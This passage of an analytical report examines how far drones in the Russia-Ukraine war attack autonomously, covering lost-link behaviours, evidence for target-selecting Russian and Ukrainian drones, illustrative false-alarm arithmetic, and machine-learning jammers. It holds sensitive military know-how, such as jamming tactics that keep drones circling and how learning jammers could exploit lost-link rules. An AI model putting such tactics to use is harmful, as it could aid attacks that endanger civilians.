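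There is good evidence that the drones could follow a route by themselves. The control screens in the SSU's videos show ArduPilot's mission software. Winberg judges in *We have the technology!*, a Swedish analysis, that some drones flew more than six kilometres on their own using satellite navigation, then held position at the last waypoint until a pilot took over. But this was the planned approach to the airfield, not a response to a lost link.

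No outside source has confirmed that any drone struck an aircraft after losing its signal. CSIS found no public confirmation of autonomous strikes, and Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) concludes that pilots probably took manual control near the targets. Weaver notes that the drones in the videos moved at about 10 metres a second, although their airframe can reach 40, and that the SSU spaced out the launches. Pilots working over a slow mobile-phone connection would have needed to fly slowly and stagger the launches. A fully autonomous attack could have sent 20 drones at once and overwhelmed the defences.

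These arguments rule out the idea that the whole operation was autonomous, but they are weaker against the SSU's narrower claim about "some" drones. The videos reached Ukraine over the control link, so a drone that lost its signal and then hit a bomber would have sent no pictures of the hit. The SSU's claim still calls for caution, because the agency also said 41 aircraft were hit, while Janes could establish 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged.

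Even if the claim is true, people had chosen the targets. The SSU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, told UNN that each pilot was assigned a particular aircraft to strike in advance and given a terrain model showing the route. Winberg suggests that planners could have set a drone's final waypoint where they expected a bomber to be parked and programmed the drone to land there and explode. This is the set-point behaviour in the table, though an observer might mistake it for AI.

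Image recognition would change that assessment, because the drone could then correct for an aircraft that had moved. CSIS thinks the SSU probably trained such software on old bombers in Ukrainian museums. Winberg traces the story to a Turkish social media account that gave no source, and finds very little support for it in the videos.

### "Terminator" mode

The 2024 trial near Chasiv Yar, which Small Wars Journal relayed, belongs to the search category, though commentators disagree about whether it was a lost-link behaviour.

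Svitan told Komersant Ukrainian in June 2026 that "Terminator" is software that activates when a drone loses communication, not a type of drone. He said the software then assesses the situation and decides on its own whether to attack. According to him, this poses no risk to Ukrainian troops because it happens well past the point from which the drone could return. That distance does not protect civilians who live beyond that point.

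Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the developer who made the original claim, gave a different account. In AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, which draws on his interview with New Scientist, he says the crew had no connection to the drone and no video. By his account, the drones flew without a link by design and searched from the start. He also says his company has not repeated the trial.

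The difference matters for judging human control. In Svitan's version, a person supervises the drone until something breaks the link, and the crew may not know when or where the search will begin. In Kokhanovskyy's, a commander decides before launch to let the drone operate unsupervised, knowing exactly what that means. Both could be true of different versions of the software, but Svitan doesn't claim to have used it, and nobody has published a recording or log of either. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) and other reports of the trial repeat the developer's account without adding an independent witness.

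### The 413th regiment and the ordinary case

Target lock is much better documented. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst and former drone operator in Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, told Business Insider in August 2026 that many of Ukraine's current drones have a target lock and can finish an attack without the pilot. 24 Канал's *Українські дрони можуть працювати за умов глушіння зв'язку та роботи РЕБ* (2026) relayed his account in Ukrainian.

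Zhluktenko gave the example of the Hornet, which can lose its Starlink signal during a sharp manoeuvre or a steep dive. The link can therefore break at the moment of attack even with no jammer nearby. He stressed that these drones are not fully autonomous, because the operator makes the final choice of target.

Several independent accounts support him. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot from the 58th brigade, call sign Mex, says he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without the guidance. Frontliner's *AI soldier* describes the same sequence. However, a researcher quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* considers the precise role of AI in the Hornet unclear. Nobody has published how often a drone finishes an attack without its link, or how often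 a pilot would have called off the attack if the link had held.

### Ninety seconds from impact

Suppose a drone is chasing a military truck along an open road. The drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and the truck drives at 60, so the gap closes at 40. The link fails when the drone is one kilometre behind the truck and the truck is one kilometre from a village. The drone needs 90 seconds to catch the truck, but the truck reaches the first houses in 60. By the time the drone could hit it, the truck would be 500 metres inside the village.

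With a working link, the pilot would see the houses come into the picture and have about half a minute to turn away, or to decide that the truck was still worth attacking. A pilot using a fibre-optic cable would normally keep that choice. Without the link, the result depends on the programmed behaviour:

- **Abort.** The drone comes down or explodes about two kilometres short of the village. The truck escapes, and the danger is to whoever is under the drone at the time.
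- **Fly on to the last known point.** The drone reaches the truck's old position after 36 seconds. The truck is by then 600 metres further along, still outside the village. The charge hits an empty road, or a car that happened to be following.
- **Continue to the locked target.** The drone follows the truck into the village and hits it among the houses. The pilot approved an attack on an open road, and the software carries that approval to a place where the pilot might have refused it.
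- **Search.** If the permitted area includes the village, the drone may find the same truck again, or attack another vehicle that its software puts in the same class. The person who drew the area decided whether the villagers would be at risk, perhaps hours earlier.

Staying locked on the truck does the most damage to the intended target, but it also brings the strike into the village. It is still the best of the three attacking behaviours in one respect, because a person looked at this truck a moment ago. Flying on to the truck's old position spares the village only because the truck was outside it when the link failed, and a minute later it would have been at the first houses.

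The drone can also lose its lock if a house hides the truck. The software then has to return to the decision tree, where the remaining options are to use old coordinates, search or abort. A pilot who thought he was approving one attack on one truck may therefore have started a search, unless the designer ruled that out. Limits on where and for how long a drone may attack can reduce the danger, but only if someone set them with this village in mind.

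### How a jammer can remove the supervision

A jammer used to protect a truck because a drone that lost its pilot usually missed or crashed. Once a drone has locked onto the truck and can steer itself, jamming no longer stops the attack but does prevent the pilot from calling it off, even if soldiers beside the truck try to surrender or civilians walk up to it.

Jamming has a larger effect on a drone with a search mode. If the software starts searching when the link is lost, a defender who jams the drone makes it pick its own target instead of following a pilot. This endangers everything in the search area that resembles a target, including vehicles the pilot had seen and decided to leave alone.

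Defenders can't see which rule a drone follows, so they can't time their jamming to suit it. Jamming still makes sense because it defeats any drone that aborts when it loses its link, and it can prevent a drone from locking on to a target if it reaches far enough. Zhluktenko, Mex and others describe drones that complete a locked attack after the link drops. There is less evidence that losing the link starts a search, a claim that rests mainly on Svitan's description.

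A designer can avoid the larger effect by restricting what the drone may do after it loses its link. It may finish an attack on a target that a person has locked, but it may not choose a new one. Drones that lose their link before a person locks a target will then hit nothing. Without this rule, hills, Ukrainian jammers or a steep dive could start a search just as Russian jamming could, so human supervision would end at moments that neither side chose.

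Some drones have no control link to lose. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian examinations of captured Russian V2U drones, which lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), summarising an investigation by The New York Times, describes drones without antennas that attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Investigators believe that an operator set the destination and that the drone chose its final target there, such as propane tanks. According to The Insider, one drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded, killing three civilians. Ukrainian experts and officials concluded that it flew without a pilot, but the computers the reporters photographed came from two other drones. If the experts are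 right, jamming a control link could not have stopped that drone or changed its behaviour, and its crew could not have recalled it after launch.

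## How far have drones moved from homing on a chosen target to searching for their own?

Most drones with guidance software still home on a target that a pilot has marked. Since 2025, a growing number have also carried software that finds possible targets and points them out to the pilot. In what appear to be trials, a few types, most clearly on the Russian side, have gone into combat able to pick a particular target without anyone's approval.

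### What a person decides at each stage

With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target and the software steers the drone to it. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of Underdog, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The test pilot placed a square cursor over a black SUV on his screen, selected "pixel lock" and took his hands off the controls. The drone dived at the moving car until he took back control just before impact. When he turned the drone around, the screen briefly showed an option to lock on to the van he was sitting in. The software follows whatever the pilot marks and doesn't need to identify it. According to CSIS, the homing system on the Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone, works in much the same way. It follows a moving object that stands out from its background and can't distinguish an armoured vehicle from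 any other.

Drones can now fly for much longer on their own after the pilot chooses a target. Early Underdog modules guided drones over the last 400 metres without the pilot, and by summer 2025 the fifth version of the software did so over the last 2,000. At 100 kilometres an hour, that increases the time between the pilot's choice and the explosion from about 14 seconds to 72.

The Bumblebee, a small drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, is typical of drones that home on a target people have chosen, despite its reputation as an AI weapon. In 2025 a Ukrainian crew used one against a warehouse near the village of Borysivka, where a surveillance drone had seen signs of a Russian drone team. Jamming had already stopped two piloted drones. The pilot and navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map, agreed that they had the right building and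 flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its link on the way down, but its software kept it on course and it hit an outer wall. Nobody could establish whether there were soldiers inside.

At the next stage, software marks possible targets, and the pilot attacks one of them, a different object or nothing. The Hornet drone has this function. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO-Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics* attributes the drone to Swift Beat, another Schmidt company. InternetUA (2026), relaying a Financial Times report from September, writes that Ukrainian drones can recognise dozens of categories of military objects and that the operator sets the parameters before launch. The pilot still chooses the target, but partly from the software's selection, and may never notice a vehicle the software missed.

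In area search, a person chooses the area and the types of target, and the software then chooses which object to attack and when. The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, told The New York Times that its software can search for a stationary target such as an oil-storage tank, identify it and hit it without a pilot at the controls.

The software has more to decide when more objects in the search area match its target list. In the Zaporizhzhia attack of July 2026, people had apparently already made the most important decision, to strike a petrol station in a city, and the drones only picked an object there. Sending a drone to search 20 kilometres of road for trucks leaves much more to the software.

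A Ukrainian drone developer with the call sign Walrus expects area search to be hard to add to a drone's other functions. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, he predicts that the biggest challenge will be combining the parts. A drone without a pilot has to make sense of the scene, keep track of where it has been and turn that information into steering commands.

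### From "not yet" to "likely"

In early 2025, CSIS's study of Ukrainian drones found that full autonomy was still absent from the battlefield. In June, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side had used AI drones at scale.

Even homing was unreliable at the time. A video from January 2024 showed a Lancet-3, a Russian strike drone, locking on to an armoured vehicle and then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said the cameras on FPV drones couldn't recognise a target 500 metres away. A captain in Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade compared developing autonomous weapons to climbing the stairs of the Empire State Building, and told The New York Times that his side was still on the first floor.

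But the Institute for the Study of War also described an exception, a new type of drone that reportedly selected targets without an operator's authorisation. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in groups of two to six. The description matches the V2U, a fixed-wing strike drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms. In April 2026 CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat, and named the V2U.

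V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile-phone networks, but those it recovered in October and November had none. The missing modems don't prove that the later drones chose their own targets, because the drones could have flown to fixed coordinates. The case that they did also rests on the onboard Nvidia computer, which reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program for finding objects in images.

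According to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked together. An operator may have directed the attack, because the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted that June and July still carried modems. The wreckage that gives the strongest evidence of autonomy seems to come from a different version of the drone.

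The Molniya drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 provide stronger evidence because both kinds of proof come from the same batch of attacks. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that the drones had no antennas and carried unencrypted computers. Ukrainian officials said they could therefore read the code and see what types of target the drones had learned to attack, including propane tanks. Only the officials have described this target list, and they haven't published it. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model. According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May.

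More wreckage may be hard to get. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptors brought down an autonomous Molniya for the first time that July. Serhii Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's defence minister, said it had a separate circuit designed to blow up the drone if someone opened the top cover.

Not everyone agreed that autonomous weapons had arrived. In the same month as CSIS's conclusion, Euromaidan Press reported, based on more than a dozen interviews, that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack. One interviewee, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, said the automatic decision-making component was "still missing". Another, Walrus, said both sides already had the capability but didn't use it widely. The disagreement is partly about whether an experimental drone counts.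 The July wreckage makes it hard to argue that no such drone exists, but it doesn't show that such drones work reliably.

### Geran drones and swarms

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with the Geran, its version of the long-range Iranian Shahed drone. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera and an AI module to 19 June 2025. That drone also had radio control, so a person could have watched the video and chosen the target. Frontliner describes a newer model, the Geran-4, as detecting and striking targets on its own, but provides no footage or wreckage as evidence.

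Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another but don't necessarily choose their own targets. Kronshtadt, a Russian manufacturer, announced in 2021 that its planned Grom combat aircraft would manage up to ten small drones, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone had used such a system in combat. V2Us may recognise one another by markings on their wings, which would allow six or seven to fly together without radio, although CSIS stresses that this is an inference. Frontliner says the V2U coordinates "dozens" of drones, far more than CSIS describes.

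Swarm software can also make decisions besides choosing a target. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* describes Ukrainian drones that decide among themselves when each should attack, based on distance, battery power and remaining munitions. They keep attacking until they recognise that the target is destroyed. Even if a person picked the target, the software decides how much force to use and when to stop, which a pilot would otherwise judge from the damage.

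### Ukraine's official position

In August 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence stated that a human operator makes the "final decision" on choosing and attacking a target. The same announcement listed "autonomous target engagement" among the tasks that algorithms now perform. The two statements are compatible if, as the ministry describes, the operator chooses the target and the drone then flies to it.

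Most of what is known about Ukrainian drones suggests that they home on targets people have chosen. The AI drones that Axe reported were spreading in July 2026 used terminal guidance. A Ukrainian commander said in June that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems in which people always made the key decisions, according to InternetUA. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported in September that the technology could not yet fully replace an operator.

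Ukraine has nevertheless tested drones that go further, even leaving aside the disputed "Terminator" trial of 2024. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said in July 2026 that the armed forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. The ministry's statement may cover only normal practice, not trials. The announcement also doesn't define "final decision", so officials may count the decision to launch a searching drone, though the phrase would then apply to any weapon that a person switches on.

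By October, public claims about drone autonomy went further than the evidence. A Radio Svoboda headline about Ukrainian forces read "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator", but the person quoted beneath it was enthusiastic about AI that spots a target from a kilometre away, before "you" can see it, and marks it with a small square. The square suggests a target to a pilot, and the description doesn't establish whether the drone needs an operator after that. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year, which implies that it did not yet do so.

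The main claims rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Date | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Bumblebee finishes its attack after losing its link | 2025 | Terminal guidance | Filmed by a second drone |
| Hornets hit vehicles on Russian supply roads | 2026 | Terminal guidance, with suggested targets | Strikes filmed; operators and analysts describe who chose the target |
| X-Drone's software finds and hits an oil tank | 2025 | Area search for a fixed object | Stated by the maker |
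| V2Us without modems select their own targets | Late 2025 | Area search | Missing modems examined in wreckage; target selection inferred |
| Molniya drones choose an object at a petrol station | July 2026 | Area search within one site | Hardware examined in wreckage; target list stated by officials |
| The Geran-4 finds and hits targets on its own | 2026 | Area search | Press report only |
| Ukraine tests target-selecting drones in Crimea | July 2026 | Area search | Stated by a former minister |
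| A human makes the "final decision" on Ukrainian drones | August 2026 | Terminal guidance or suggested targets | Stated by the ministry |

Footage is poor evidence of who chose a drone's target, though it is good evidence that the drone hit something. Wreckage can show that nobody was able to intervene. Ukraine examines fallen Russian drones and shows them to reporters, whereas the two Russian technical reports on the Bumblebee that The New York Times describes were intelligence documents. Public evidence on Ukrainian drones comes mostly from their makers and officials, so Russia may look further ahead in area search than it is.

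### Why searching produces more mistakes than homing

A drone that searches for its own targets has no pilot to judge whether a truck is military, so its mistakes depend on how many other vehicles are around as well as on how good its software is.

Suppose, as an illustration, that an area contains 200 vehicles, ten of them military, and that the software detects 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. On average, it will correctly flag 9 of the 10 military vehicles (0.9 × 10) and wrongly flag 9.5 of the 190 civilian ones (0.05 × 190), so more than half of its detections will be mistakes. The same software would look impressive in a test with equal numbers of tanks and cars.

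If the software only suggests targets, the pilot sees all 18 or 19 boxes and can reject the wrong ones. A pilot who rejects nine out of ten wrong boxes leaves about one civilian vehicle in danger. If the drone searches alone and attacks the first vehicle it flags, there is about a one in two chance that the vehicle is civilian. Sending more drones doesn't average out this error, because a bus that looks like a missile launcher to one drone will look like one to the next.

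Whether limits set before launch amount to human control is disputed, but they do change these numbers:

| Illustrative search | Military vehicles of the chosen type | Civilian vehicles | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct detections | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide area, all military vehicles | 10 | 190 | 90% | 5% | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| The same, with weaker detection | 10 | 190 | 70% | 5% | 7 | 9.5 | 42% |
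| Small area near a depot | 5 | 5 | 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 0.25 | 95% |
| Wide area, tanks only | 4 | 190 | 90% | 5% | 3.6 | 9.5 | 27% |
| Wide area, tanks only, fewer false alarms | 4 | 190 | 90% | 0.5% | 3.6 | 0.95 | 79% |

Narrowing the search area helps if it excludes more civilian vehicles than military ones. In the example, the small area near the depot contains half of the military vehicles and almost none of the civilian ones. The search also has to be limited in time, because a road that is empty during a curfew may be full of buses the next morning.

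Narrowing the target types helps only if the remaining types look different from civilian vehicles. If the software looks only for tanks but its false-alarm rate stays the same, a larger share of its detections will be false, because there are fewer real targets among the same number of cars. The improvement in the last row comes entirely from the lower false-alarm rate. A tank's turret and tracks make that rate plausible, but a supply truck or a van, like the one about to be hit in the Hornet picture that Axe published, has no such features.

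Where a drone searches affects how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for targets. Few civilians drive near the front line, so even mediocre software would flag few civilian vehicles there. The supply roads that mid-range drones now attack, up to about 240 kilometres behind the front, also carry ordinary traffic. Keeping a pilot connected is hardest on those roads, and a searching drone would make the most mistakes there.

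Most of the figures needed to turn this illustration into an estimate are missing. The Ministry of Defence says its Avengers software detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in drone video, taking 2.2 seconds for each item, but its announcement does not include a false-alarm rate. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that his software identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. That is the confidence score the software gives each answer, which may differ from the share of answers that are correct.

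Practitioners also disagree about how well the software detects targets. The person quoted by Radio Svoboda praised AI for seeing what a pilot can't, but an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press in April that AI-assisted drones regularly missed tanks that sharp-eyed pilots had spotted. Distance and the camera may explain some of the difference. Another Ukrainian programmer, call sign Jack, said detection becomes much less reliable when the target is only a few pixels wide.

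Any measured rate can also go out of date. Stepanenko said that after Operation Spider's Web, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them so that recognition software would no longer match them with its stored images. Snow can have a similar effect. A drone that homes on a pilot's mark can still hit a repainted bomber because the pilot has recognised it, but a drone that searches alone may fly past the bomber and continue until something else in the area resembles a target on its list.

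## Is machine learning automating the contest over the radio spectrum?

Machine learning is only partly automating the contest, as far as public evidence shows. Researchers have built radios and jammers that learn from each other, but almost entirely in simulation. At the front, software helps, but soldiers still seem to work out most of the responses to a new signal. The question matters because the pace of the radio contest affects how long a drone crew can count on its link, and so how much it needs the guidance software described above.

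### A loop that soldiers already run

Some drones that lose their signal turn back toward the last place where it was stable. In Laichter and Moroziuk's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), an officer with the call sign "Secret", whose unit handles electronic warfare for Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defence Brigade, says his soldiers exploit this by switching a jammer on and off. The drone turns back when they jam it and comes forward again when they stop, so they can keep it circling until it runs out of fuel.

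Cognitive electronic warfare hands the steps that Secret's soldiers go through to software:

1. Sense the radio signals in the area.
2. Classify them, for example as a particular type of drone link.
3. Choose a response.
4. Judge whether the response worked.
5. Adjust, and start again.

The fourth step, judging whether the jamming worked, is hard because a jammer can't see the pilot's screen. It has to infer its effect from whether the drone swerves, falls or carries on. Karen Haigh, who wrote a textbook on the subject, says in JED's *How AI is Rewriting the Rules of EW* (2026) that militaries have historically been poor at checking whether their actions have the intended effect.

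Older jammers and radio-warning systems work from a library of known signals, with a stored response for each. When a new signal appears, analysts have to record it, study it and load a new entry. A machine-learning model can sort signals that aren't in the library, but Haigh doesn't consider it cognitive if it stays the same, like a model that scans luggage at an airport. According to Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, she told a conference that a cognitive system has to assess the situation, make decisions and learn. Much of what companies sell as AI for EW would not meet that definition.

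| Type of system | Response to an unfamiliar signal | What changes during use | What testers can check beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | Ignores it, or uses the nearest stored response | Nothing, until someone loads a new library | Every stored response |
| Trained model, then frozen | Sorts it by its resemblance to the training data | The choices, but not the software | The finished software, in a sample of situations |
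| Model that keeps learning | Tries responses and favours those that work | The rules by which it chooses | The starting version and any fixed limits |

*Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) traces the idea to the "cognitive radio" that Joseph Mitola proposed in 1999. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025) describes a 2010 DARPA project called BLADE, which aimed to develop jammers that would detect an unknown radio, learn to jam it and measure the result. A second DARPA project, for radars, followed in 2012.

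### Posing the choice as a learning problem

Most researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each and learns to favour those that score well. They must define a state (what the program knows when it chooses), a set of actions and a reward (the score).

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*. In their first experiment, the state is only whether the jammer hit the radio's last transmission, the actions are different transmission strengths, and the reward is how much data could get through. The program estimates the value of each action in each state. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks at random in case it has overlooked a better one. The estimates also count later rewards, because a strong transmission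 now may attract the jammer a moment later.

Researchers can model the jammer's choice in the same way, with the reward reversed. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* (Abdolkhani and Hamouda, 2025), the simulated jammer's reward is the negative of the radio's data rate.

The problem is much harder when both the radio and the jammer are learning. Suppose each picks one of two channels, and a message gets through only if they pick different ones. If the radio uses channel A 70 per cent of the time, the jammer does best by always jamming A, and only 30 per cent of messages get through. The radio then moves to B, and the jammer follows. If the radio instead picks between the channels at random with equal odds, half its messages get through whatever the jammer does. When the jammer also does this, neither side can do better by changing its strategy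 alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Two learners may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists. Each treats the other as part of its environment, which therefore changes whenever the other learns. The radio and the jammer may keep switching between A and B in response to each other indefinitely. Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025), in *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, warn that a radio may lose much of its advantage if the jammer changes strategy before the radio has finished learning.

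### What the experiments found

All four experiments below are simulations. The fourth, in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk, 2026), comes from the Kyiv Aviation Institute.

| Experiment | Who learns | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagduyu and colleagues | The radio | A radio with fixed settings | From 2 to 85 times the total reward, depending on the set-up |
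| Zhang and colleagues | Radio and jammer | Standard reinforcement learning; equilibrium strategies | Up to 70% fewer training runs; 10% more data than at equilibrium |
| Abdolkhani and Hamouda | Radio and jammer | Three other learning designs; an ideal radio with perfect knowledge | Highest data rate of the learning designs; training levelled off |
| Grekhov and colleagues | The radio; the jammer predicts from past hops | Different jammer strengths, with and without error correction | The radio learned to hop almost at random |

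The 85-fold gain is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline radio always transmitted at full power, so a jammer 100 times as strong always detected it and drowned it out. The learning radio learned to transmit at a power too low for the jammer to detect. When the jammer moved, which happened three times in 20,000 training runs, the radio was jammed briefly and then recovered. In a second set-up, the radio could also change how it encoded its data, and the scoring gave partial credit for garbled transmissions. The gain there was about threefold, and twofold when the radio had two channels to choose from.

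Sagduyu's jammer reacts to the radio but doesn't learn. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) tested a learning radar against a similar jammer, which reacted according to rules written in advance. The radar improved sharply after around 600 rounds and matched or beat the best fixed strategy.

Zhang and colleagues did test their radio against a learning jammer, under the motto "learning faster than the jammer". The radio could do 10 per cent better than the equilibrium only because the jammer wasn't playing its own equilibrium strategy. The jammer was still making mistakes the radio could exploit, and a better jammer would presumably make fewer. In the simulation, the receiver also tells the transmitter which channel to use through a separate control link that the jammer overhears but doesn't jam, a protection that a drone at the front doesn't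 have.

Abdolkhani and Hamouda provide some evidence that a radio and a jammer can settle into stable strategies even when both are learning. Their radio's average data rate levelled off after about 1,000 of 2,500 training runs. But a steady average doesn't prove that the two strategies had stopped changing, and the test was small, with only five channels and 30 time slots.

In the Kyiv simulation, the jammer tries to predict the radio's next channel from its earlier hops. The radio learns to hop almost evenly among 16 channels, the same strategy as the coin toss between A and B but with more options. A jammer that can cover one channel at a time then hits about 6 per cent of transmissions. The researchers' reward included a small bonus for variety, which pushes the radio toward this strategy. They also argue that ordinary frequency hopping is vulnerable to such a jammer even when it uses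 truly random numbers. That is hard to reconcile with their own result, since a truly random sequence has no pattern to predict. Against this kind of jammer, machine learning seems mainly to have reproduced good frequency hopping.

Most trials with real equipment don't involve machine learning. *StormWave* (2026) presents a portable platform for testing how well ground and airborne radios withstand interference over the air, and lists learning-based interference as future work. It cites one learning jammer that researchers had already put on programmable radios, though that is closer to a laboratory test. If a radio learned during a real attack, some of its mistakes would lead to the loss of drones, which doesn't happen in simulated training.

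Armies are interested. A US Army programme for small businesses paid for Sagduyu's work, and one of Zhang's co-authors is at the Chinese military's Army Engineering University.

### What armies are using

*The Silent Electronic Battleground Shaping the Future of Warfare* (MacDonald and Nikolaienko, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, makes the most direct claim about the front, that both sides are "increasingly using AI" to jam and to avoid jamming. Skuratov (2026), in *Україна збиває російські балістичні ракети без Patriot*, summarises the report in Ukrainian and relays some figures. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces says that electronic warfare suppresses 70 to 95 per cent of radio-controlled drones in his team's sector. Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian company, detected more than 11,500 Russian drones in a year and neutralised about 7,500 of them, or 65 per cent. These figures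 show that jamming works, but not how much of the success is due to AI.

The best example of a response within a fraction of a second may not involve machine learning. Russia has fitted drones with Chinese antennas that work out where jamming is coming from and avoid it. Antennas of this kind normally calculate their response by a fixed method. Ukraine's Night Watch unit, which uses a system called Lima to send false navigation signals, responded with a new version of Lima. Russia then increased the number of antenna elements from four to 32. The antennas react almost instantly, but engineers had to design new equipment for each change that shifted the advantage.

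This work still depends heavily on people. Secret expects his soldiers to identify unfamiliar signals themselves, try out countermeasures and share what works with other units. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Electronic Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a Ukrainian system that combines detection, identification and suppression, and intercepts a drone's video to check what it has found. If the description is accurate, the system automates much of the process, but it could do so with a fixed library of known signals and no machine learning.

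According to RUSI's *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, an army can program the same radios for many electronic warfare tasks and use algorithms to produce large numbers of jamming signals, each tailored to its target. A tailored signal needs less power than plain noise for the same effect. Algorithms could make signal preparation, one part of the adaptation cycle, much faster even if soldiers still chose when to jam.

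The United States seems no further ahead in operational use. Military & Aerospace Electronics wrote in December 2025 that the US military had deployed some cognitive electronic warfare tools for testing, but that full operational use "has not happened yet". Its examples include a $6.4 million Air Force contract for software that recognises radar signals missing from existing libraries. In July 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported that the American companies L3Harris and Shield AI had tested drones that detect and neutralise threats without an operator. Haigh attributes the delay more to procurement rules and poor cooperation between the services than to the science.

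Outsiders will find it hard to tell when this changes. Armies keep their jamming methods secret, and a jammer that runs quickly through a stored list can look like one that learns. A good test of learning would be whether a jammer gets better over several attempts, without an update, at blocking a signal missing from its list. No public account from Ukraine or Russia describes such a test.

### If countermeasures change in seconds

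If a jammer changed its method every ten seconds, no ministry could approve each change. Even if approval took only a day, the jammer would have changed its method 8,640 times by then.

Nobody approves each hop of a frequency-hopping radio, but testers check the program that chooses the hops. This works for a system with a fixed library, and reasonably well for a model that no longer learns, although testers can try only some of the situations it will meet. It fails when the system keeps learning, because the software in use after a week may no longer be what they tested. Lundgren and Wood (2026) conclude in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that systems which learn in real time and may alter their own program "almost certainly cannot" go through the testing that weapons require.

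Jammers and radios don't select people to kill, so armies may accept more risk with them than with targeting software. But their mistakes can still cause harm. Ukrainian jammers already bring down Ukrainian drones, and around the time Night Watch says it diverted two ballistic missiles, many phones in Kyiv showed their location as Peru. A learning jammer with no limits on its frequencies could disrupt more than its operators intended.

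A learning jammer might also discover how to exploit a drone's lost-link behaviour, as Secret's soldiers did by hand. For example, a drone might be programmed to search for targets after losing its link for a set time. The jammer's program would score well if interruptions made the drone turn away from the vehicle the jammer was protecting, even if the drone then attacked something else nearby. Neither side's testers would have examined that combination of jamming and lost-link behaviour.

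An opponent can also mislead a system that learns. Haigh recalls researchers who fooled a stop-sign recognition model in 2017 by putting sticky notes on the signs. She recommends more varied training data, but says no system is foolproof.

The argument that links will become riskier is stronger, but it applies mainly to bands that jammers already cover. Russia's change of frequency in July 2024 worked for weeks because Ukrainian jammers didn't cover the new band. Better software can't make a jammer transmit on a band its hardware doesn't support, so a switch to a new band could still give weeks of advantage. Within the bands a jammer does cover, the time needed to jam a new frequency could shrink from weeks to seconds, and a pilot could lose a frequency that had worked at take-off.

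That would give commanders another reason to want terminal guidance, but both armies had already adopted it to counter jammers, which the available evidence suggests were mostly controlled by people.

### Could smarter radios keep the pilot in control?

Adaptive radios could also reduce the need for software that flies the last stretch, because the pilot keeps the link if the radio can evade a jammer as fast as the jammer can follow. Research on this extends beyond single drones. *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies learning to the links within a swarm, and *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming* (2026) looks at vehicles that switch to another network when a jammer attacks the first. The possible benefit is large, because radio interference caused about two-thirds of the failures that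 Jajcay counted in his FPV team.

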